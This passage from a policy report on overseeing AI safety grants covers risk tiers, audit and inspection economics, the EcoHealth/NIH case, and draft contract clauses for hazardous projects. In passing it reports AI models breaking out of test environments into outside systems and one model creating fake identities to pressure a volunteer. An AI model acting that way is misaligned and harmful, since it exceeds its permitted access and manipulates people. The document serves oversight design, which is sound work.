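The funder can also check some projects below the threshold at random. If it checks a tenth of them, a grantee with one small grant has a 10% chance of being checked. If a grantee has split a project into four small grants and each is selected independently, the chance that at least one is checked rises to about 34%. The funder can also use these checks to learn whether the threshold is in the right place. If it keeps finding Tier 3 work in Tier 1, the screening questions need rewriting.

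### The EcoHealth Alliance grant

A grant for coronavirus research shows how an event threshold can fail. In May 2014 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, awarded EcoHealth Alliance a five-year grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses emerging in people. EcoHealth passed some of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. That October, the White House paused federal funding for experiments that might make certain viruses, including relatives of SARS and MERS, more harmful or easier to spread among mammals.

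In May 2016, after reading EcoHealth's latest progress report, NIH asked whether the project fell under the pause. EcoHealth wanted to build chimeras, viruses made from parts of different coronaviruses. It answered that they were very unlikely to be dangerous, and offered to stop and tell NIH if any grew much more than expected. NIH accepted this and decided the pause didn't apply.

NIH then wrote the offer into the grant. The threshold was growth more than one log, or tenfold, above that of the parent virus. If a virus exceeded it, EcoHealth had to "stop all experiments with these viruses" and send NIH the data. The condition appears in the *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which NIH is part of.

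NIH accidentally left the condition out of its 2017 grant notice, then changed it in the June 2018 notice. The new version used wild strains instead of the parent virus as the comparison. EcoHealth had to notify NIH immediately but was no longer explicitly required to stop. Further research on the virus might then need a review.

The report on the grant's fifth year, which ended in May 2019, was due at the end of that September. EcoHealth started it in NIH's online system in July 2019 but didn't submit it. Under the department's rules, NIH should have followed up within 30 days of the deadline, but it didn't ask for the report until July 2021. EcoHealth filed it on 3 August, nearly two years late.

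NIH concluded from the report that a virus had grown by more than one log, and that EcoHealth should have reported this immediately. EcoHealth disputed this, saying it had already described the experiment in its fourth-year report. NIH's experts thought the two reports more likely described different experiments. They asked for the Wuhan laboratory's original notebooks to settle the matter, and EcoHealth forwarded the request, but NIH never received the notebooks. NIH has said it doesn't believe either experiment had anything to do with the virus that causes COVID-19.

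The HHS inspector general's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023) blamed both organisations. NIH had recognised the risks and had reasonable procedures, but it didn't follow them and missed chances to act sooner. It also never explained how, or how fast, EcoHealth should give "immediate" notice. The auditors agreed with NIH that mentioning a result in an annual report doesn't count as immediate, but they didn't judge the science themselves. They also found $89,171 of improper spending, on items such as bonuses and travel, which was about 1% of three grants worth roughly $8 million. An oversight threshold based on money would have led auditors to this spending but not to the virus result.

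HHS suspended EcoHealth from federal funding on 15 May 2024 and proposed a longer ban (*Action Referral Memorandum*, 2024). EcoHealth maintained that NIH's system had locked it out when it tried to file the report. NIH's logs showed no lockout and showed EcoHealth using the system on 72 days between July 2019 and July 2021.

In January 2025 EcoHealth dismissed its president, Peter Daszak. It also offered to accept an independent monitor and to give up research on recombinant viruses, which combine genetic material from different sources. HHS replied that the changes came too late to be believable. On 17 January it barred EcoHealth and Daszak from federal funding for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

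### Why the one-log condition was weak

The threshold was better than most because NIH had set a number in advance and, at least in the 2016 version, crossing it had a clear consequence. It was still weak for two other reasons.

One was that NIH relied on the grantee to measure the growth. The Wuhan laboratory did the measuring, and EcoHealth passed on the results. EcoHealth's staff were in regular contact with the laboratory, and HHS OIG counted at least 20 in-person meetings between 2014 and 2019, but EcoHealth had no copies of the notebooks when NIH asked for them. Both organisations also had a reason to read an ambiguous result as harmless, since exceeding the threshold could have interrupted their research.

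The other weakness was that nobody followed up on the missing report. Late paperwork is so common in research that NIH's staff could easily have taken it for a minor lapse, but on this grant a report was one of the few ways NIH could learn that a virus had crossed the threshold. NIH also renewed the grant in July 2019, about two months before the report was due. Daszak later wrote in an email that once NIH had renewed the grant, EcoHealth assumed it didn't need to file the report. If NIH had made the renewal depend on the report, it would probably have seen the result in 2019.

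The problem went beyond one grant. The Washington Times (2023) quoted a finding that NIH had not received 81 of 109 annual audit reports due from a group of foreign grantees. The reports were missing even though the grantees had crossed a money threshold, which is the easiest kind to measure.

The five-year ban may deter other grantees, but it came more than five years after the grant year in question ended. That was too late to halt an experiment while it was still running, which is the purpose of a stop-and-report condition.

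A funder of AI safety work could fix most of this with little effort. Suppose the firm running Project C must stop if the model completes more than an agreed share of the hacking tasks. The software that scores the runs can send each result to the funder and the firm at the same time, so nobody has to decide whether to report it. The agreement should give the deadline for a report in hours, because people disagree about what "immediately" means. A late report should itself count as an event. The funder should ask for it within days and, if it still doesn't arrive, hold back the next payment or move the project up a tier.

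Numerical thresholds only cover dangers that somebody thought to measure. Before July 2026, few people would have listed "creates fake identities to pressure a volunteer" as a stopping point. The agreement should therefore also cover unexpected results, as NTI's guidance does for biology.

### When a project should change tier

EcoHealth's grant covered only one family of viruses for five years. An AI safety project can go through several generations of models in two years, and a set-up that was safe with the first models may be dangerous with later ones.

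The UK AI Security Institute had judged internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models. After its July incident, it wrote that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". Its staff must now justify internet access each time instead of allowing it by default.

The following events should force a new rating:

| Event | Why the old rating may be wrong |
|---|---|
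| A new model, or a new version of the same one | It may be able to do things that the earlier model couldn't |
| New access, such as the internet, outside accounts or stored passwords | A failure can reach more people |
| Weaker safeguards, whether or not anyone intended it | The rating may have assumed that the model would refuse |
| A changed method, such as larger models or several agents working together | The assessor rated a different experiment |
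| A dangerous capability stronger than the assessor expected | The hazard score is out of date |
| New staff in key roles, a new site or a subcontractor | The capacity score describes somebody else |
| A new plan for what to publish or release | Nobody can take back a model that others have downloaded |
| An accident or near miss, on this project or one with a similar set-up | Both projects may rest on the same false assumption |

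The last event matters because the breaches in Irregular's tests came to light only through an accident at OpenAI.

After each event, the funder can start by going through the screening questions again. It needs a full assessment only if an answer has changed, or if the model or the access goes beyond what the original rating assumed. A full assessment after every event would take up most of a busy testing firm's time, and the firm would soon stop reporting small changes. A firm like Irregular, which may have only two or three days to test a model, can agree in advance on a rating that covers any model up to a stated level of ability, as long as the model runs on the same closed network. A stronger model, or one with an outside connection, would need fresh approval.

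The funder shouldn't rely on the grantee alone to notice changes, as NIH did. It can watch for new model releases and accidents in the news, and write to every project that might be affected. It can also give each rating an expiry date, so that a grantee who reports nothing doesn't keep an old rating indefinitely.

Projects should be able to move down a tier as well. If the team running Project B finishes its experiments and deletes its models, most of the Tier 2 duties no longer protect anybody. Grantees will be more willing to report changes if some of those changes reduce their oversight duties.

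The hardest change to spot is a gradual one in a project that started out harmless. Suppose that after a year the theorists in Project A decide to try their rules on real AI agents that can browse the internet. The budget and title stay the same, and it may feel like a natural next step. But one of their screening answers has changed from no to yes, so under the Tier 1 rules they have to tell the funder before they start, which takes one email.

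## Deciding how much monitoring each project gets

A tier fixes a project's duties, but the funder still has to decide how often somebody checks the work. That depends on whether the checks are meant to deter deliberate violations or catch mistakes. The prospect of an inspection can discourage a grantee from breaking the agreement on purpose, for example by billing for staff who don't exist. If a grantee makes an honest mistake, such as leaving a test machine connected to the internet, monitoring helps only if somebody finds the mistake in time.

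### Deterring deliberate cheating

Suppose a grantee could gain £10,000 by claiming for work it never did, and would lose £100,000 in funding if the funder found out. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the penalty times the chance of detection exceeds the gain, so the funder needs at least a 10% chance of detecting it. If the grantee also had to repay the £10,000, about 9% would be enough.

A large penalty therefore lets the funder inspect less often, but few funders can impose one. A small nonprofit can't pay a fine larger than its assets, and a team that expects no further grants has little future funding to lose. If the most the funder can take away is £20,000, the chance of detection has to be 50%. The funder may also need to inspect more often than this because inspectors can miss false claims. An inspector who spots only half of them has to visit twice as often.

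Deterrence does nothing about honest mistakes like Irregular's, because nobody there had decided to leave the test machines online.

### What happened when auditors were certain to come

A road-building experiment in Indonesian villages gives unusually direct evidence that audits deter theft. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), Olken studied 608 villages in Java that were about to surface a road with government money. The average project cost about $8,900, and each village normally had a 4% chance of a government audit. In 283 villages, chosen at random in clusters, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would present the results at a public village meeting.

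To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and worked out how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors collected local prices and asked workers what they had earned. Olken compared this estimate of the road's true cost with the village's accounts and counted the difference as missing spending. Some material always disappears during construction, so Olken also built four short test roads to measure the normal loss.

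In villages with the usual small chance of an audit, 27.7% of the spending was missing, compared with 19.2% where an audit was certain. Including smaller structures such as culverts gives a similar drop, from 29.1% to 19.9%. One analysis of the road figures shows a fall of only 4.8 percentage points, which could be chance, but most of the estimates are close to eight or nine.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the corrections auditors made. Auditors checked some villages during construction and the rest only after engineers had measured the road, and Olken found no significant difference between the two groups. A funder that wants to deter cheating should therefore tell grantees about its audits before they spend the money.

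Almost a fifth of the money went missing even when villages were sure to be audited. Auditors found problems in 90% of the villages, but these were mostly procedural faults such as missing receipts. They rarely found proof of theft, so officials could expect no punishment even when they were sure of an inspection. The audits worked best where the village head faced an election within two years and had more to lose from a bad report. Olken estimated that missing spending there fell to about 6%.

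The audits also led project officials to give more jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't check. Olken had separately tried to get villagers to monitor the projects themselves, by sending out hundreds of invitations to the meetings where officials explained their spending. *Monitoring Corruption* (Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista, 2020), which builds on the experiment, found that these efforts reduced missing spending only in villages without an audit. Similarly, colleagues in a laboratory who used to question a careless set-up could start leaving that to the funder's inspector.

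An audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468, so it was worth the money. Olken suggested that a 25% or 50% chance of an audit might achieve most of the benefit for much less, but the experiment tested only chances of 4% and 100%.

### Why some checks should be random

If the funder inspects every March, anyone who wants to cheat only has to follow the rules in March. Economists and mathematicians study this problem with inspection games, models in which an inspector with limited resources faces someone tempted to break the rules. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the field to work on arms control in the 1960s.

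Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the basic result with ticket inspectors in Munich. Passengers have no reason to pay if inspectors never check. If inspectors check everyone, all passengers pay, which leaves the transport company with a large wage bill, no income from fines and a reason to cut inspections. Once it does, passengers start dodging fares again. The model reaches equilibrium only when inspectors check at random, with a probability equal to the fare divided by the fine. For a €3 fare and a €60 fine, that is one passenger in 20. The rule is the same as for the grantee, with the fare as the gain and the fine as the penalty.

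In the model, fines exactly cover the cost of inspections. In 1997, Munich's treasurer complained that the real inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus thought one reason was that habitual fare dodgers had learned to recognise the inspectors. A funder that always sends the same person with the same questions could have a similar problem.

A grantee can also count visits to work out when no more are coming. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, works out how an inspector should spread a few inspections over a longer period. If there is one inspection in twelve months, and the penalty for being caught is ten times the gain from cheating, von Stengel's formula gives the visit a 1 in 22 chance of falling in each of the first eleven months and a 1 in 2 chance of falling in the last. The inspector favors the last month because a cheat in this model behaves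 while an inspection remains and breaks the rules once it is over.

One promised visit a year is therefore a weak deterrent, even if the funder hides the date. The funder can do better by drawing lots every month, giving each grantee a 10% chance of a visit regardless of past visits. About 28% of grantees would get no visit in a given year, but none could ever be sure that inspections were over. With 60 grants, the funder's staff would make about six visits a month, which is steady enough to plan for. In these models, an inspector gains by publicly committing to a random schedule, so the funder should announce the 10% chance and keep only the names and dates secret.

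Random visits are a poor way to use a whole inspection budget, though. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) worked with an Indian environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at a group of industrial plants, assigning the extra visits at random. The plants' compliance with pollution rules rose only slightly. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year and might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, the inspections the regulator chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, although it had poor information about the plants.

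A funder should aim most of its checks at the projects that worry it and choose the rest, perhaps a fifth, at random, so that no grantee can assume it will never be checked.

### How many reviews an honest grantee needs

For honest mistakes, the funder can compare the cost of a review with the harm it is likely to prevent. Let L be the loss the funder expects from mistakes in a year with no reviews, calculated as the sum of each possible harm times its probability. L has to include harm to outsiders, who may suffer most of it. Let c be the cost of a review and m the number of reviews in a year.

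Early reviews usually catch the most obvious faults and leave less for later ones to find. In a simple model, m reviews prevent a share 1 − exp(−km) of the loss, where k measures how effective each review is. If k is 0.5, one review prevents 39% of the loss, a second prevents 39% of what is left, and so on.

The funder wants to minimise the remaining loss plus the cost of reviewing:

L × exp(−km) + cm

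An extra review is worth doing as long as it prevents more loss than it costs. The benefit of a little more reviewing is kL × exp(−km), and setting this equal to c gives the best number of reviews:

m = (1/k) × ln(kL/c)

Suppose a review costs £2,000, k is 0.5, and the expected losses for projects A, B and C are £10,000, £100,000 and £10 million.

| | A: theory | B: deceptive models | C: cyber test |
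|---|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without reviews | £10,000 | £100,000 | £10 million |
| Best number of reviews a year | 2 | 6 | 16 |
| Cost of the reviews | £4,000 | £12,000 | £32,000 |
| Cost as a share of the grant | 0.4% | 8% | 40% |
| Expected loss that remains | £3,700 | £5,000 | £3,400 |

Monitoring should rise with risk, but much more slowly. Project C's expected loss is a thousand times Project A's, yet it gets only eight times as many reviews. Each tenfold increase in expected loss adds between four and five reviews. Under the formula, a project with an expected loss below £4,000 gets no reviews. Because reviews come in whole numbers, the cut-off is in practice about £5,100.

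Grant size is a poor guide to how much monitoring a project needs, just as it is for setting tiers. Spending a fixed 2% of each grant on monitoring would pay for nine reviews of Project A, one of Project B and none of Project C.

### Where the formula breaks down

Nobody knows the expected loss from a project like C. The £10 million figure might represent a 1% chance of a £1 billion disaster, and there is no record of past disasters to check either number against. But the best number of reviews doesn't depend much on the expected loss. It is 11 if the true figure is £1 million and 20 if it is £100 million. A funder that can guess the expected loss to within a factor of ten will choose roughly the right amount of monitoring.

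The effectiveness of each review matters more. If k is 0.1 instead of 0.5, Project C needs 62 reviews, Project B needs 16, and Project A should have none because a review would cost more than it saved. A funder should try to design a better review before paying for 62 weak ones.

The formula also treats a 1% chance of losing £1 billion as no worse than a certain loss of £10 million. This is a bad way to assess harm that nobody can reverse or pay for, though it may suit an insurer with thousands of policies. Timing also matters more for that kind of harm. If Project C's tests last three days and its 16 reviews are spread over the year, nearly all of them will come after the danger has passed. Most should take place before the first run or during the tests. If the possible harm is still unacceptable with those reviews in place, the funder should change the experiment or refuse it.

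The most serious problem is that reviews can all miss the same fault. The formula assumes that each review has a fresh chance of catching whatever the earlier ones missed. Suppose instead that a tenth of Project C's expected loss comes from faults that this type of review can't detect, such as an open internet connection when the reviewer reads only progress reports. The formula then gives 15 reviews instead of 16, but the remaining expected loss rises from about £3,400 to about £1 million. More reviews of the same type wouldn't reduce it. The funder would do better to replace several of them with different checks, such as having an engineer try to reach the internet from the test machine or having somebody read a sample of the transcripts.

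### A trial of heavy and light monitoring

Clinical researchers have tested whether more monitoring reduces mistakes. Stenning and colleagues explain in their report on the TEMPER study that monitoring visits to hospitals became standard in industry trials in the 1990s, after well-known cases of data fraud. Much of the work is comparing forms with original records, which is slow and expensive.

*Risk-adapted monitoring is not inferior to extensive on-site monitoring* (Brosteanu, Schwarz and colleagues, 2017) describes the ADAMON study, which randomly assigned 213 hospitals and other sites in 11 non-commercial trials to heavy or light monitoring. Under heavy monitoring, visiting monitors checked all the data for every patient. Under light monitoring, the amount depended on the trial's risk. In low-risk trials, monitors visited each site once and checked key data for at least a fifth of its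 patients. In intermediate-risk trials, they visited more often, especially at sites with noticeable problems. On average, the heavily monitored sites had 2.1 times as many visits and took 2.7 times as much of the monitors' time.

Independent auditors who didn't know which sites had been heavily monitored then checked the files of 1,618 patients for major problems, such as an ineligible patient or an unreported serious side effect. They found at least one major problem for 64% of patients at the heavily monitored sites and 59% at the others.

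These raw figures mix easy and complicated trials, so Brosteanu and colleagues compared sites within each trial. The estimated effect was −0.04 (95% confidence interval −0.40 to 0.33) on a log-odds scale, where zero means no difference. They had decided beforehand to call light monitoring good enough if the interval stayed below 0.60. At most, heavy monitoring might have reduced the share of patients with a major problem by about eight percentage points.

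The result supports spending less on monitoring ordinary projects, but it doesn't cover the most dangerous ones. Brosteanu and colleagues left out high-risk trials because the light monitoring plan for those was nearly as intensive as the heavy one. They also say they haven't shown that site visits are unnecessary.

Neither amount of monitoring seemed to prevent mistakes. Patients who joined a site late in a trial had no fewer problems than those who joined early, which suggests that staff didn't learn from the visits. Monitoring helped mainly by getting mistakes repaired. The monitors recorded 432 problems with consent, and the auditors no longer found 298 of them. An AI safety funder should expect less benefit from visits made after something has gone wrong, because a hospital can often correct a consent form afterwards but an AI developer can't undo a break-in.

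Heavy monitoring did look better for getting serious side effects reported, which matters to such a funder. The auditors found 290 cases in which a site had reported a serious side effect late or not at all. Sites never reported 18% of the cases under heavy monitoring and 31% of those under light monitoring. This wasn't the study's main question, so the difference is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be careful about cutting checks on whether grantees report accidents.

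Rates of major problems ranged from 18% of patients in one trial to 99% in another, and the researchers attributed part of this to needlessly complicated or ambiguous rules. More monitoring visits can't fix such rules. If half of a funder's grantees fill in the same safety form wrongly, the funder should rewrite the form.

A funder also shouldn't judge its monitoring by how many problems each visit finds. *Generating evidence on a risk-based monitoring approach in the academic setting* examined 43 studies monitored under the ADAMON approach, where monitoring cost $166 per documented finding. High-risk studies had fewer findings than the others, possibly because stricter regulation had made their staff plan better. Extra visits to those studies might still be worthwhile because one serious mistake there could do more harm than dozens of undated signatures.

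Cheaper checks may be a better investment than more visits. In clinical trials, central statistical monitoring means looking for odd patterns in the data from all sites without travelling to any of them. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to writing trial protocols, says the evidence for this is stronger than for some other types of monitoring. An AI safety funder could have a program test every day whether a supposedly isolated machine can reach the internet, and alert both sides if it can. Once the program exists, each test costs almost nothing, so the funder has no reason to limit how often the test runs.

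### The burden on small groups

Researchers already complain that oversight takes too much of their time. According to the National Academies' *Simplifying Research Regulations and Policies* (2025), a typical US academic spends more than 40% of their research time on administrative and regulatory work. AAU, an association of American research universities, says the estimate comes from a survey of more than 11,000 researchers. IBM Center for The Business of Government's *Reducing Administrative Burden in Federal Research Grants to Universities* gives 44% for 2018. These figures cover all kinds of administration, and safety checks are probably a small part of it. But an AI safety funder's requirements would add to an already heavy administrative workload.

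Rules burden small institutions most because much of the cost of compliance is fixed. The National Academies cite a survey on the cost of complying with one data management and sharing policy. Institutions with more than $100 million a year in federal research funding expected to spend nearly $1.4 million a year, and smaller ones just over $1 million. Some small and medium-sized institutions turn down research that carries even a slight risk. In AI safety, that could leave the hazardous projects to a few large organisations, including the AI companies themselves.

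This is a good argument against giving every project the same oversight, but a weaker one against overseeing dangerous work. If each review also takes up £1,000 worth of the grantee's time, its cost rises from £2,000 to £3,000. Under the formula, the best number of reviews then falls from two to one for Project A (the theorists), stays at six for Project B, and falls from 16 to 15 for Project C (the hacking test).

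The funder should keep its lowest tier, Tier 1, very light and avoid adding to its yearly report and occasional random check. The National Academies make a similar case for matching rules to risk, partly because time spent on harmless projects isn't available for dangerous ones. Funders could also accept each other's forms, so that a grantee with three funders only has to describe the same server once. AAU reports that the burden comes from the combined demands of many agencies and offices, not from a few exceptionally onerous tasks.

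A lighter bottom tier won't help a five-person group that wants to do Tier 3 work. The group needs the same checks as a large firm but has fewer people to deal with them. If the funder wants such groups to take part, it has to pay for the monitoring on top of the research. For Project C, that would mean a budget of at least £112,000 instead of £80,000.

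## Writing reporting, audit and stop-work terms into the agreement

A funder that has decided how often to review a project still needs the right to carry out those reviews. If the agreement doesn't let the funder inspect the test machines or stop an experiment, the grantee can refuse, and the funder's only option may be to end the grant.

DSIT, the UK government's science and technology department, has published the standard agreement for the Alignment Project grants it funds itself. The programme's other backers may use their own agreements. DSIT's is a template with blanks for the research plan and budget, so a signed copy may contain more. But applicants can't usually negotiate the standard terms, according to DSIT's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), so most grantees probably sign something close to the template.

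### What the Alignment Project agreement covers

The grantee sends a report every month, and DSIT reviews the project against agreed performance measures. A schedule lists each month's deliverables and payment. DSIT pays only when it is satisfied that the grantee has done the work and paid for it. The grantee has until the tenth working day of the next month to claim, and DSIT pays within 30 days of approving the claim. A grantee that pays a bill on 1 June might get the money back in mid-August, or later if approval is slow.

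After a review, DSIT can let the project continue, change the size of the grant, redefine the performance measures, require remedial work, recover unspent money or end the agreement. If it requires remedial work, the grantee has to submit a plan with steps and a timetable.

One organisation receives the grant and is responsible for everyone else involved. If DSIT wants money back, that organisation must repay it even if it has already passed the money to a partner.

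Within six months of the end of its financial year, the grantee must provide audited accounts or an auditor's certificate showing that the grant paid for the funded work. DSIT and the National Audit Office, which audits government spending, can carry out their own audits, with access to documents, premises and staff, until seven years after the agreement ends. The grantee and its staff may not do anything that conflicts with their obligations under the agreement, and the grantee must have procedures for managing bias and conflicts of interest.

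The grantee is in default if, among other things, it spends the grant for another purpose, gives DSIT materially misleading or inaccurate information, makes unsatisfactory progress, or commits any breach that DSIT considers material. DSIT can then suspend payments, reduce the grant, demand back some or all of what it has paid, or terminate the agreement. If DSIT thinks the grantee can fix the problem, it must first give notice and a reasonable chance to do so. Either side can also end the agreement without giving a reason on 30 working days' notice. DSIT recommends that projects last four to six months, so this notice period of about six weeks is long.

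This agreement gives DSIT strong control over money and delivery. DSIT pays after the work is done, so it will rarely have to recover a large sum. It should also notice a stalled project within a month or so.

### What a financial audit can show

An auditor can check that a grantee paid the researchers named in the budget and has invoices for its computers. If the budget includes a security engineer, the auditor can confirm from the accounts that the grantee paid someone for that job, but not whether that person tested the machines.

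The audit may also come too late to affect the project. If a project runs from April to September at an organisation whose financial year ends on 31 March, the yearly assurance under the DSIT agreement could arrive a year after the work finished.

Many audits are poor even as checks on money. The *Report on National Single Audit Sampling Project* (President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency, 2007) tested the quality of the single audits that US law requires of larger grant recipients. Reviewers examined the auditors' work on 208 audits, chosen at random from more than 38,000 for the year to March 2004.

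| Estimated share of all single audits | Recipients spending $50 million or more | Recipients spending $500,000 to $50 million | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 63.5% | 48.2% | 48.6% |
| Of limited reliability | 12.5% | 16.1% | 16.0% |
| Unacceptable | 24.0% | 35.7% | 35.5% |

The results are better by value, since acceptable audits covered 92.9% of the federal money in the sample. But that figure mostly reflects a few very large recipients. Among smaller recipients, which are more like the typical AI safety nonprofit, acceptable audits covered only 56.3% of the money.

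An audit can be unacceptable even if the grantee misspent nothing. The usual fault was missing evidence. In about 60% of audits, the auditors had no record of testing whether the grantee complied with some or all of the rules, though they may have done the tests without writing them down. More seriously, in 16 of the 208 reports, the auditors wrongly stated that they had given a programme the full audit required for major programmes. The President's Council on Integrity and Efficiency attributed most of the faults partly to a lack of professional care, and recommended compulsory training and possible penalties for auditors.

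These figures are more than 20 years old, and the rules have changed since. But according to *Single Audit Quality* (2007), testimony from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, people had worried about the quality of these audits since Congress passed the law requiring them in 1984. One likely cause is how the auditors are hired and paid. Pasachoff (2020), a legal scholar who studies federal grants, explains that grantees pay for their own audits, and that private auditors are sometimes reluctant to report problems because they want to be hired again the next year. State auditors tend to be stricter. A funder can reduce the effect of this reluctance by choosing the auditor itself, or by having a second auditor check a few of the files.

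### What the agreement leaves out

The DSIT template has no term on hazardous results, access to models or security incidents, although some of its general duties might cover them. One of these requires the grantee to notify DSIT immediately of any event that interferes or threatens to interfere with the project, including anything that could damage the reputation of DSIT or the project. This would surely cover a model breaking into a company, but it might not cover a near miss known only to the team or a dangerous result from an experiment that is going well.

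The grantee must also report any failure to meet its obligations "as soon as reasonably practicable". But a team that leaves a test machine online has failed to meet an obligation only if it promised to keep the machine offline. It may have made that promise in its application, which forms part of the agreement. If the documents conflict, the application ranks last, behind the funding letter, the standard terms and the other annexes. A funder that relies on a safety promise should therefore copy it into the funding letter.

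The right to audit has a similar weakness. DSIT can check whether the grantee is complying with the agreement, but if the agreement contains no safety duties, an auditor has no standard for judging safety.

When a grantee defaults, DSIT can suspend payment but can't order the work to stop. It can change the scope of the project on reasonable written notice, so that the grantee can no longer spend the grant on the dangerous part. That takes time, and under the rules on notices, an email sent at six on a Friday evening counts as received on Monday. A determined grantee could also continue with other money.

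The agreement could penalise a grantee for stopping voluntarily. A team that pauses may have nothing to deliver that month, so it can't claim its payment, and DSIT could treat the slow progress as a default. DSIT would probably be reasonable about this, but somebody deciding whether to halt a test shouldn't have to guess how it will respond.

The grantee must also hold adequate insurance and cover any claims against DSIT that result from its actions. These terms protect DSIT, but they don't help a victim recover losses beyond what a small grantee and its insurer can pay.

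Many Alignment Project grants are for theory, where extra safety terms would only add paperwork. But the programme also accepts projects that investigate new threats, and DSIT bases its monitoring on a project's duration and value and does not mention hazard. DSIT requires no laboratory visits, though the government researcher assigned to a project typically calls the grantee once a month and may arrange to meet in person.

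### How other funders' terms compare

Some funders ask for much less. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on emerging technologies, typically awards grants of $10,000 to more than $300,000, according to its *AI Safety Grant Program* (2025). It usually pays the whole grant at once and asks for two progress reports a year, covering spending and results. For large projects lasting several years, it may pay in instalments tied to milestones. Applicants have to disclose matters such as criminal proceedings and bankruptcy, but the programme's published conditions include nothing on hazards or incidents.

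These terms suit a small team writing forecasting software, which could spend its time on the software instead of monthly claims. They are a poor fit for hazardous work such as automated red-teaming (using software to attack AI systems and find their weaknesses), which the programme also funds, because a funder that has paid everything in advance has no later payment to withhold.

The *Individual Grant Funding Letter* (2024) from ARIA, a UK government agency that funds ambitious research, has terms closer to what hazardous work needs. ARIA reviews each grant quarterly, and grantees must meet its staff where the work takes place, at a reasonable frequency and on agreed dates. Grantees whose work could affect the public must consider the risks to people's physical safety and security and take suitable precautions. An AI funder would need to widen that duty, because a stolen password or a leaked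 database may not physically endanger anyone.

If ARIA suspects fraud or another financial irregularity, it can suspend the work itself as well as the payments. An AI safety agreement should extend this power to safety problems, since an escaped model is at least as good a reason to halt an experiment as a suspicious invoice.

### Clauses for hazardous work

The clauses below are meant for projects in the upper oversight tiers, and a funder can add them to its standard terms as an annex. ARIA's letter has a space for such changes. The wording is deliberately plain, and a lawyer would need to adapt it.

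#### Reporting incidents

> Tell us within 24 hours of first suspecting that a model has acted on a system outside the agreed list, that someone has used a model without permission, or that a required safeguard was off. If harm may be continuing, phone us within an hour. Send a full account within ten working days.

The main choice is whether the reporting deadline runs from when the grantee suspects an incident or from when it confirms one. Waiting for confirmation avoids false alarms, but an investigation can take weeks. If ten high-tier projects each raise one false alarm a month, and each alarm takes an hour to handle, the funder spends 120 hours a year on them and also has to keep somebody on call. That is a modest burden for hearing about a real incident on the day. A deadline in hours also avoids a dispute like the one over EcoHealth's "immediate" notice.

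The agreement should also require an evaluator with several clients to warn each client whose tests used the faulty set-up, and to tell any outsiders who may have been harmed. The evaluator can do this without naming its other clients. One evaluator's mistake affected four AI companies in 2026, so the funder should make sure no confidentiality agreement prevents these warnings.

#### Pausing the work

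> You must stop the affected work at once if a result passes an agreed limit, or if you find something unexpected that could seriously harm people outside the project. We can also order a stop for safety reasons, and we will give you those reasons in writing. Work restarts when we both agree. We will pay your staff for up to four weeks of any pause made in good faith.

The general duty, like the one in NTI's biology guidance, covers dangers that nobody foresaw when agreeing the limits. But "unexpected" and "seriously" are vague, so some teams will stop when they don't need to. If a team costs £7,500 a week, a two-week pause costs £15,000. The funder should pay for it, because a grantee that has to pay has a reason to decide that the result was expected and keep working.

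A funder could misuse its power to stop work, for example to delay an embarrassing result. Requiring the funder to give written reasons for a stop makes this harder. If the two sides can't agree on a restart within a week, an outside expert named in the agreement could decide whether work resumes.

#### Inspection

> You will let us, or an inspector we choose, examine the machines, accounts and logs the project uses and question the people who run them. We will give you two working days' notice, except after an incident, when we may give none.

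The DSIT agreement gives auditors access to documents, premises and staff, but doesn't mention computer systems. A grantee could argue about whether a server log is a relevant document, so it's worth listing machines and logs by name.

The agreement can set how much notice inspectors must give before a visit. A surprise visit gives a more accurate picture, but the engineer who understands the system may be away. Inspectors might also see another client's data or an AI company's secrets. To reduce that risk, the grantee can keep the project on separate machines and the inspector can sign a confidentiality agreement, but the machines and the inspector cost money.

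#### Keeping records

> Keep the transcripts, machine settings, access lists and safety test results securely until two years after the project ends. Every month, send us a list of all test runs and their settings.

DSIT requires grantees to keep invoices and other spending records for seven years but has no matching rule for records of experiments. How long to keep experimental records is partly a guess. Anthropic's January 2026 breach went unnoticed in its files for about seven months, so a company allowed to delete transcripts after six months could have destroyed the evidence before anyone noticed the breach.

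With the monthly list, the funder doesn't depend entirely on the grantee's files after something goes wrong. The full transcripts should usually stay with the grantee. Copying them all to the funder would make it less reliant on the grantee, but records of hacking or biology tests may help an attacker, and each extra copy must be protected.

#### Subcontractors

> Before anyone else works with the project's models, data or test machines, you must get them to accept the same duties on incidents, pauses, inspection and records. Their contract must let us enforce those duties directly.

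Under the DSIT terms, the grantee is responsible for its partners, who must keep records of their spending. These terms settle who must repay the money, but they don't give an inspector access to a partner's laboratory. EcoHealth's funder asked it to obtain a partner's notebooks and never received them.

Some suppliers will refuse the clause. A large cloud computing company is unlikely to change its contract for an £80,000 project. The funder can exempt suppliers of standard services if the grantee configures and checks the service itself. A consultant who only edits the final report doesn't need the clause either.

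#### Review before publication

> You will send us any planned publication 30 days before it comes out. We may ask you to remove or delay specific details that could help someone cause serious harm, and we will explain why in writing. We have no say over your conclusions. If we don't reply within 30 days, you may publish.

DSIT decides on publication limits case by case, so the researcher is unsure at the start which limits will apply. ARIA requires grantees to publish within 18 months of the funding ending, unless they need to protect confidential information or intellectual property, or have another substantial reason for delay and ARIA's written consent.

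It is difficult to decide whether the funder should be able to require changes to a paper or only request them. A right to require changes would let the funder prevent publication of a working attack method, but would also let it suppress criticism. The outside expert who settles disputes over pauses could also settle disputes over changes. Even a quick review can delay researchers by up to a month and may make them miss a conference deadline.

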